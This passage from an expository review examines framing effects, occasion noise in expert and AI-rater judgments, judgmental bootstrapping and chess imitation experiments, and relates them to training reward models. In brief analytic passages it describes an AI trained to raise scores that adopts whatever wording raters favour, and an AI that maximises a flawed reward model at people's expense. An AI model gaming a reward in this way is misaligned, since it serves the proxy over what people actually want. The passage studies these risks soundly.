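Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that answers in their data depended on whether a problem came first or second, while an "at least" reading should have the same effect in either position because the wording is the same. They also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The first point is weaker than it looks, because people who wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer would have moved towards an even split however they read the numbers.

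Other results are harder to defend as reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the two combinations side by side, all chose the better one.

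The objection also explains little about the boxcar dilemmas, where only the order changed, or about the student who priced his bets knowing all the odds and prizes.

Even when a frame carries information, copying people's reactions to it could cause problems. Taking a hint from a speaker's wording is sensible as long as speakers choose their words to fit the facts. But training a model to raise its scores rewards it for using whichever wording raters prefer, whether or not the facts support it.

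### Why more raters do not cancel a frame

McDonald and colleagues note that if two equivalent wordings lead to answers that can't both be right, at least one answer is wrong. Framing experiments can therefore reveal a shared error even when nobody knows the right answer.

Collecting more judgments does not reduce this error, because the frame pushes most people the same way. Kühberger reports that, across more than 40 studies of problems like the disease problem, 63 percent of people chose the sure program in the "saved" version and 41 percent in the "die" version. If a developer took the majority vote of 101 independent raters with those tendencies, the sure program would win more than 99 percent of the time in the "saved" version, and the gamble would win about 97 percent of the time in the "die" version. A single rater would make those choices only 63 and 59 percent of the time. Majority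 voting therefore makes the answers to each version more consistent, but it also makes them depend more on the wording.

Replacing the raters may not help much either. Klein and colleagues found that effect sizes depended far more on which effect they tested than on whom they tested, though most of their samples came from relatively Western, educated and rich societies.

Varying the wording works better. If half of the raters saw each version, about 52 percent would choose the sure program overall, and neither frame would decide the result. But the developer would get a nearly even split instead of a clear answer, which fits the view that people construct some preferences only when asked. The method also works only for differences in wording that the developer thinks to vary.

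## Studies that ask experts and AI raters the same question twice

People's answers can change even when the wording and order of the questions stay the same. To measure this variation, called occasion noise, researchers ask someone a question, wait until the person has probably forgotten their answer, and ask it again. They have done this with several kinds of experts and, more recently, with people whose judgments are used to train AI models.

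### How a noise audit separates the parts of noise

A full noise audit gives many professionals the same cases, and gives each of them some of the cases twice. Level noise comes from differences in overall severity, since some judges give longer sentences than others whatever the case. Pattern noise comes from people's reactions to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. The rest is occasion noise. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

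total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

An auditor can estimate level noise by comparing the judges' averages over all the cases, but needs the repeated cases to estimate occasion noise. If a judge proposes five years for a robber in March and seven years for the same robber in June, half the squared difference, or 2, estimates that judge's occasion variance. One pair gives a very rough estimate, so the auditor averages over many pairs. The remaining variation is pattern noise.

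Pooling many people's judgments reduces all three parts, while asking one person many times reduces only the last.

The insurance audit described earlier measured only the total. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman explains that the calculation divides the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*, one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55 percent of the $13,100 average, the same as the median in the audit. Claims adjusters at the company differed by 43 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Both figures compare different employees, so they don't measure how often an underwriter would contradict their own earlier price.

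The best-known sentencing audit has the same gap, because each judge saw each case only once. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues asked 208 federal judges to sentence hypothetical offenders in 16 cases. Two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021). The mean sentence was seven years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book *Noise*. In the book, they calculate a total noise of 3.4 years, made up of 2.4 years of level noise and 2.4 years of pattern noise. The pattern noise figure includes any occasion noise, since the judges never sentenced the same case twice.

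Short invented cases may also exaggerate inconsistency. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* objects that these cases leave out detail, that the judges have nothing at stake, and that mixed samples of judges make it hard to tell noise from systematic effects such as experience. The criminologist Uhl, whose research the University of Cambridge describes, calls answers to such cases "cheap talk" and suspects that some of the apparent inconsistency is due to inattention.

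### Retested fingerprint examiners, and forecasters

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1 percent of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and the changes were concentrated on borderline pairs.

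The examiners repeated none of their four false matches from the first occasion, but they again ruled out 30 percent of the true matches they had wrongly ruled out before. If those mistakes had been random, they would have recurred at about the overall rate for this kind of mistake, which was 7.5 percent in the original test. So some pairs of prints lead the same examiner to make the same mistake twice. Examiners corrected most of their wrong exclusions the second time, but a model trained on both sets of decisions would still learn the mistakes they repeated.

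Once outcomes are known, researchers can estimate noise without asking anyone the same question twice. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, fitted a statistical model to forecasts from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The model treats each probability forecast as a response to an internal signal. Information is the part of the signal's variation that tracks what happens, noise is the rest of that variation, and bias is a constant shift towards yes or no. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything has no noise but also no information, so low noise alone is not a sign of good judgment.

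Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Their definition of noise is broader than occasion noise because it includes any stable quirk unrelated to the outcome. Their method also needs outcomes, which rarely exist for questions such as whether an AI's answer was too cautious.

### Repeated moral choices and text labels

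For moral questions, a retest is often the only available check. Developers who learn people's moral preferences from surveys almost always ask each question once, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). In that study, participants said which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients swapped and their features in a new order. In the larger of two experiments, which had 52 people in the analysis, those six appeared twice per session.

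Participants gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on average for the three easy choices, and 86 to 88 percent of the time for the three contested ones. The lowest possible figure is 50 percent, because a person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time. Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same contested choice would agree only about 80 percent of the time. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six choices.

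Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they rushed. Answers were about equally stable whether people took a few seconds or much longer. On the contested choices, people were slower when they departed from their usual answer. In one case they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. Participants also had to confirm every choice, and changed it less than 2 percent of the time. Answers were less stable, however, when a person's other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, much as people are slow and error-prone when choosing between gambles of nearly equal value.

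They also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting them to so few choices. Simulated participants who followed one fixed rule reached only 89 percent agreement, though this was still well above the figure for real people.

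Labels for ordinary text seem to be less stable. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts and label them again two weeks later. Each of four tasks used 50 texts, and the tasks included deciding whether a message is offensive and whether one sentence follows from another. Workers gave the same label 74.2 percent of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few bad workers can't explain the result. These rates are probably lower than for typical texts, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed.

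Two different workers gave the same label 66.7 percent of the time, so they disagreed on 33.3 percent of labels, while a single worker disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.8 percent. Roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people would therefore remain even if they all had the same underlying view. The same calculation for the contested kidney choices gives a little over 40 percent, so a larger share of the disagreement there came from lasting differences between people. Researchers who see only one label from each person can't separate inconsistency from lasting differences, and attributing all disagreement to values would be a serious mistake for the text labels.

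Very few researchers check whether labellers give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well labellers agreed with themselves.

### Retests of people who rate AI answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies to have people repeat the kind of comparison that reward models learn from. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times, or 68 percent.

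People preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. People could also rate the answers about the same, which counted as a change, so not all of the 24 changes were reversals. On the other hand, the researchers had picked pairs of answers with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier to repeat.

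A rater's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their next choice, but the limit is higher than the rate at which they repeat their own choices. By the arithmetic of Birnbaum's error model, someone who departs from their usual answer 15 percent of the time will repeat an earlier choice 74.5 percent of the time, while a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 85 percent of the time. The two figures are closer together if the person is certain about some comparisons and flips a coin on the others.

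The reward model in this study predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences, and people repeated those preferences 73.9 percent of the time when asked again. Ignoring ties, a perfect model would have scored between 74 and 85 percent, so the reward model may not have had much room to improve. But that limit applies to predicting single choices. A model that always predicts a person's usual answer has learned what they prefer, even if it gets 15 percent of their choices wrong.

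Ratings changed less in another small retest. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, and later showed them some of the pairs again in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings for each kind of similarity, 16 to 19 matched the original, and none moved by more than one point. However, people may find similarity easier to judge than quality.

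| Study | What people judged twice | Time between judgments | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | Whether two fingerprints match | About 7 months | 89–90% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Contested choices between kidney patients | Up to 2 weeks | About 80% (calculated) |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for disputed texts | 2 weeks | 74% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI answers is better | 3 days | 68% |
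| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two AI answers are | Not stated exactly | 67–79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks offered different numbers of options and some researchers deliberately chose hard cases. The two larger studies of non-experts, one by Boerstler and colleagues and the other by Abercrombie and colleagues, collected thousands of repeated judgments but did not ask people to rate AI answers. There is still little evidence on how consistently people do that.

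### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in existing data rather than running a retest. In the PRISM dataset, people talk to AI models and score the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.91 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.66 percent) in PluriHarms.

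Neither figure is a true retest rate. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers from the AI. In the others, the person had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and one may have been better. A wider check of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs found a rate of 54.9 percent, but it also matched pairs by prompt, so it probably has the same problem.

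When the prompt, answer and model all had to be the same, 44 inconsistent pairs remained, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person said "Hello" to a model, got a friendly greeting back, and scored that same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, judging that nobody could plausibly have a real preference about them. They attributed 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, as with the answer about Kanye West, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. Every inconsistent rating of generic content turned out to be a non-attitude, which they take as support for these categories.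 But they had classified the cases partly by whether the content could support a preference, so this result was close to guaranteed.

The greeting may also have received different scores for a simpler reason. PRISM shows people several models' replies to their opening message, so a plain greeting might score badly next to a livelier one and well next to a broken one. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not count the exact repeats that received similar scores.

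The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. In four of the pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores was the right response. The remaining three pairs asked for the same thing in different words:

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
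|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The software and reactor requests produced large differences about equally often. The changes for the software request went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, as noise would. But the average score for the reactor request fell by 15 points, so a model trained on these scores would learn to treat one wording as less harmful.

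Rating the two wordings differently is an error only if they are equivalent. The first reactor request is about raising reactivity quickly while "ignoring alarms", and the second is about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful rater might find the first more worrying. One researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.

### Whether inconsistent raters are also more lenient

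Ghafouri and colleagues' most worrying claim is that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to judge requests less harmful. Inconsistency scores and harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65, and the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If they are right, pooling everyone's ratings would make a model more permissive than the most consistent raters.

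The problem is how they measured inconsistency here. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected for random groups of that person's ratings

This measures how much a person's ratings vary between different requests on the same theme. A strict rater might give 100 to three requests about weapons, while a more lenient one gives them 40, 65 and 90 because some are more dangerous than others. The strict rater's scores don't vary, so that rater counts as perfectly consistent. The lenient rater counts as less consistent, even if they would repeat all three scores a month later. A negative correlation could therefore appear without any occasion noise.

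Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure to find that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters, some from the whole group and some from the more consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. If the more consistent half is simply stricter, filtering makes the panels stricter, which will change some verdicts.

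The size of the effect is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is about 11 percent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and only the two counts combined come close to 18.6 percent. Many of the prompts are contentious by design, which makes a majority of five easy to overturn.

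None of this shows that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Inconsistent raters could also be hard to screen out in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency.

They have better support for their claim that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistency. They report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases reliably, and the kidney experiment found much the same. But some ratings in PRISM do look careless. One person gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, and 1 to the same reply another time. For training, the cause of the inconsistency matters less than whether careless ratings systematically favour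 certain replies, such as those that look longer or more polished.

### What agreement between raters leaves out

Developers usually check agreement between raters instead of asking the same rater twice, and the results vary widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. *Play Favorites* (2025) used trained in-house raters, and all three people who rated an answer agreed 81 percent of the time. The mental-health experts described earlier had near-zero agreement. Clear guidelines and easy distinctions probably explain much of the difference.

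Even good agreement can depend on how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave ten raters differently worded versions of the same scoring instructions and reported a kappa of 0.80 over 650 items. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The paper also cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters confirmed the task was the same.

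High agreement between raters rules out a lot of noise, but raters who share an error would also agree. Retests likewise miss an error that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developer also meant "emotionally supportive". That rater would pass every retest and still teach the model a narrower meaning than the developer intended.

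Some occasion noise may be shared too. Judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature, according to a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the book *Noise*. All the judges in a city share this error on the same hot day, even though it looks like noise in one judge's sentences over a year.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that something similar could happen to people who rate AI answers. Raters at the same contractor may have the same workload and see the same distressing material. If stress makes them prefer, say, more soothing answers, the reward model could learn that preference as if it reflected quality. There is no data on this hypothesis yet, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare answers. An ordinary retest might not detect the effect, because raters who were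 stressed both times could give the same answer twice.

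## Statistical models of individual judges

If an expert's judgments are partly noise, a model that learns only the regular part of them could be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists tested this idea decades before language models existed. In a method they call judgmental bootstrapping, they fitted a simple formula to one expert's past judgments and then used the formula in the expert's place. The method is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique also called bootstrapping. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind" (Dawes, 1979, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*).

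Suppose a clinician rates several hundred patients from their scores on the same few tests. A researcher can use linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings, without knowing whether the ratings were right. If the clinician rates similar patients differently on good and bad days, no fixed set of weights can reproduce the difference, so the resulting formula mostly leaves it out. But if the clinician always gives one score too much weight, the formula will too. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports three studies in which such formulas improved companies' production decisions.

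### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built a statistical model of each of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic the profile looked. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between these ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect.

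The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average copy 0.31. Of the 29 copies, 25 scored higher than the clinician they imitated, and the other four scored lower by 0.01 or less. When Goldberg fitted each copy to about 123 profiles and tested it on the other 738, the copy scored higher than the clinician 79 percent of the time.

Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient reached 0.35, better than copying one clinician. Copying this average did no better, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 using the same 11 scores, so the clinicians were weighting the scores badly even as a group, and neither averaging nor copying corrected this. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce the error.

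### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained when a copy will beat its judge with the lens model equation, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on how people judge things they can't observe directly from cues that they can. The equation splits a judge's accuracy, r, into four parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | What it measures | Illustrative example | Goldberg's average clinician |
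|---|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| G | How closely the formula that copies the judge agrees with that best formula | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Rs | How well a linear formula predicts the judge's own ratings | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| C | How well the judge's departures from their own formula track what the best formula misses | 0.10 | 0.08 |
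| r | The judge's accuracy | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| G·Re | The copy's accuracy | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The copy follows its own formula perfectly, so its Rs is 1. The second half of the equation then disappears, leaving G·Re.

In the illustrative example, the first half of the equation gives the judge 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42. The second half adds 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.05, for a total of 0.47. The copy scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It gains 0.14 by being perfectly consistent but loses the 0.05 that came from the judge's knowledge that a linear formula can't express.

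A formula fitted to real outcomes would score 0.70. The copy still falls 0.14 short of that because it keeps the judge's wrong weights on the cues. With more ratings from the same judge, the copy would only reproduce those wrong weights more precisely.

In Goldberg's data, consistency raised the copy's accuracy by about 0.07 and the lost knowledge lowered it by nearly 0.05, so copying improved accuracy by only 0.03. The best formula was more accurate than the copy by 0.15, five times as much.

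Researchers usually call Rs "consistency", but it also falls when a judge follows a nonlinear rule. A clinician who reacts only when two scores are high together could repeat every rating exactly and still have a low Rs. To separate noise from such rules, researchers need to ask for the same judgment twice, as in the retests of fingerprint examiners. Goldberg cites earlier research in which linear formulas predicted many judges about as well as the judges' own repeated ratings did. This suggests that most of what the formulas miss is noise.

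### When copying improves on the judge

The copy wins when the noise it removes matters more than the knowledge it loses:

G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

In the illustrative example, the judge would do as well as the copy only if C were about 0.3, three times its assumed value. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, compared conditions of this kind with results from many studies. He concluded that copying improves judgments slightly in almost any realistic task, so people can use it even where nobody can measure the outcome, as is often the case when developers train AI on human judgments.

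*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 settings from 86 papers.) On average, judges' predictions correlated 0.55 with the actual outcomes, and linear models of the judges correlated 0.64. The averages were 0.81 for G (the correlation between the predictions of the judge's model and those of a linear model of the outcomes), 0.79 for Re (how well the outcome model fits the outcomes), 0.80 for Rs (how well the judge's model fits the judgments) and 0.05 for C (the correlation between the two models' errors).

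The gain from copying was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. Experts had more of the knowledge that a linear copy loses, with an average C of 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices. Copying also helped less when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves.

These averages may overstate the copies' accuracy, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the equation instead of testing each copy on new cases. Most of the settings came from laboratory experiments, and more than half had only two or three cues.

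*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) is a later meta-analysis of 35 studies in which judges received no feedback. Copies again did better than the judges on average, and did best where the outcome was objective, but the results did not clearly confirm the difference between experts and novices. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that correcting for measurement error and similar problems increased the estimated gain from using copies.

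Results vary a lot between studies. In one that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests, and the statistical models scored 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the people they imitated.

The result can also depend on how researchers prepare the cues. Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of copying, a study of 43 bank loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and their copies 72 percent. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and fitted the copies again, 72 percent of the copies were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

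### Equal and random weights

Goldberg, Dawes and others first explained these results by saying the formula extracts the expert's underlying policy and discards the noise. Dawes later pointed out that comparing the formula with the expert can't show this. If the expert's policy matters, a formula with the expert's weights should also do better than one with arbitrary weights.

Dawes and Corrigan made that comparison in 1974 with data from five studies. They put all the cues on the same scale and fixed each one's direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. Then they chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the copies. Formulas that gave every cue the same weight beat the copies in all five studies.

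Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, without modeling the individual psychologists, and compared how well the two predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

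| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
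| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Job performance, company A | 0.17 | – | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Job performance, company B, first sample | 0.16 | – | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Job performance, company B, second sample | 0.13 | – | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The last column overstates how well the fitted weights perform, because researchers tested them on the same cases they used to fit them. On new cases, equal weights did better than fitted weights in all three student studies.

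Random weights work because moderate changes to the weights hardly affect the ranking of typical cases, as long as each cue still counts in the right direction. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated cues, X and Y. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y reverses the weights, but their results correlate at 0.80.

So the copies' advantage over the judges came mostly from consistency. The expert's knowledge still matters, because someone has to choose the relevant cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. But the weights that the copies learned were usually worse than equal weights. When experts weighted some cues more than others, they mostly chose the wrong ones, and the copies kept those mistakes.

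Dawes concludes that people are much better at choosing and measuring cues than at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded predicted survival. Statistical models that copied the doctors' ratings would not have helped, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list the advantage of such models in this study as −0.01.

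Yu and Kuncel also simulated an extremely inconsistent judge by drawing new random weights for every candidate. This judge scored 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12 in the three samples, so at company B it did about as well as the psychologists. However, 23 to 30 psychologists had assessed the candidates in each sample, and Yu and Kuncel could not analyse each psychologist separately. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from differences between psychologists rather than from individuals contradicting themselves.

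### Cues that the formula lacks

Experts often reply that they notice things a formula leaves out. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction.

Yu and Kuncel accept that such cues exist but doubt that they help much overall. The psychologists in their study had met the candidates and may have had their CVs and test results, yet they predicted performance less well than equal weights did. Cues like the broken leg are rare by definition, and people tend to see them where they don't exist. An expert who overrides the formula too often can lose more accuracy on ordinary cases than they gain on unusual ones.

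Yu and Kuncel also cite Karelaia and Hogarth's work as evidence that experts have little knowledge beyond what a linear formula captures. That is true of the average across all judges, but much less true of the experts, whose C of 0.17 nearly cancelled out the benefit of consistency. C can't show whether experts used information beyond the listed cues or combined those cues in a useful nonlinear way. In either case, a linear copy loses useful knowledge that a more flexible model with access to the same information as the expert might keep.

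### How far the comparison with AI training holds

Like these formulas, a reward model learns from judgments without access to the right answers. It can average out noise while keeping a rater's consistent mistakes. A language model that imitates people's answers may also reproduce the noise, though developers can remove much of it by sampling at a low temperature, which makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time.

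Goldberg's copies had 11 inputs, all of which psychologists already considered relevant. They could not have learned a prejudice about a patient's handwriting, because handwriting was not one of the inputs. A neural network, however, reads the whole text of an answer and can use anything in it that predicts the rating. It can therefore learn both subtle knowledge and subtle mistakes that a linear formula would miss.

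Bootstrapping researchers also needed outcomes to test whether copying a judge had worked, and Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without them. Many judgments of AI answers have no outcome to check against, so nobody can calculate G or Re for them. Camerer's result gives some reason to expect copying to help even then, but only if the judge has some skill. If G is negative, meaning that the judge's rule tends to predict the opposite of the outcome, the lens model equation implies that greater consistency makes the judgments worse.

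The most important difference is that wrong weights in a linear formula do little harm only when the cases are typical. Suppose an AI has 10 points of effort to divide between X and Y, people want 2X + Y, and the copy has learned X + 2Y. The two formulas rank ordinary cases similarly, but an AI that maximises the copy's score will put all 10 points into Y. People then get a result worth 10 to them, when putting all the points into X would have given them 20. Training changes an AI's answers to suit the reward model, whereas Goldberg's patients did not change their questionnaire scores to suit the formula.

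## Theorems and chess experiments on copying fallible experts

Goldberg's formulas gave one score per patient, so copying a clinician automatically removed most of the noise. A language model learns a probability for every possible answer, including the wrong ones that people sometimes give. Whether it does better than those people depends partly on how it picks from these answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a model can beat every expert it learned from, which they call transcendence. They tested the idea in *Transcendence* by training models on the games of weak chess players.

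### Why imitation alone cannot beat the best expert

Suppose k experts answer questions, and each expert is equally likely to be the one who answers any given question. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that has unlimited data and can fit any pattern will learn the average of the experts, or mixture:

f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] ÷ k

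If the model gives answers in proportion to these probabilities, this is the same as picking an expert at random for each question. The model's average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times that answer's reward. Because this sum is linear in the probabilities, the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts find the best move 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the model finds it 60 percent of the time.

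Low-temperature sampling avoids this limit by changing the probabilities before the model answers. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely answer. Because the model has learned the average of the experts, its most likely answer is the one that would win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this vote does better than the best expert, so does the model at any low enough temperature.

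The simplest case is a single expert who knows the right answer but often picks at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random 90 percent of the time. The expert gives the right answer 19 percent of the time (10 percent from knowledge and 9 percent by luck) and each wrong answer 9 percent of the time, so a copy that always gives the expert's most common answer is right every time.

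The same numbers arise with ten experts who each know one of ten topics perfectly and guess at random on the others. On any question, one expert gives the right answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly, so the right answer again gets 19 percent of the answers given. Each expert is right 19 percent of the time across all topics, but the low-temperature copy is always right.

### Models trained on weak chess players

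For the chess test, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict what came next. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage of the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the first model. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

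Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because the players it learned from were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves of players rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups. But this measure excludes most middlegame positions because they are too rare, and varied moves are not necessarily independent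 mistakes. A small model that never sees the board may also be unable to play much better than 1500, whoever it learns from.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

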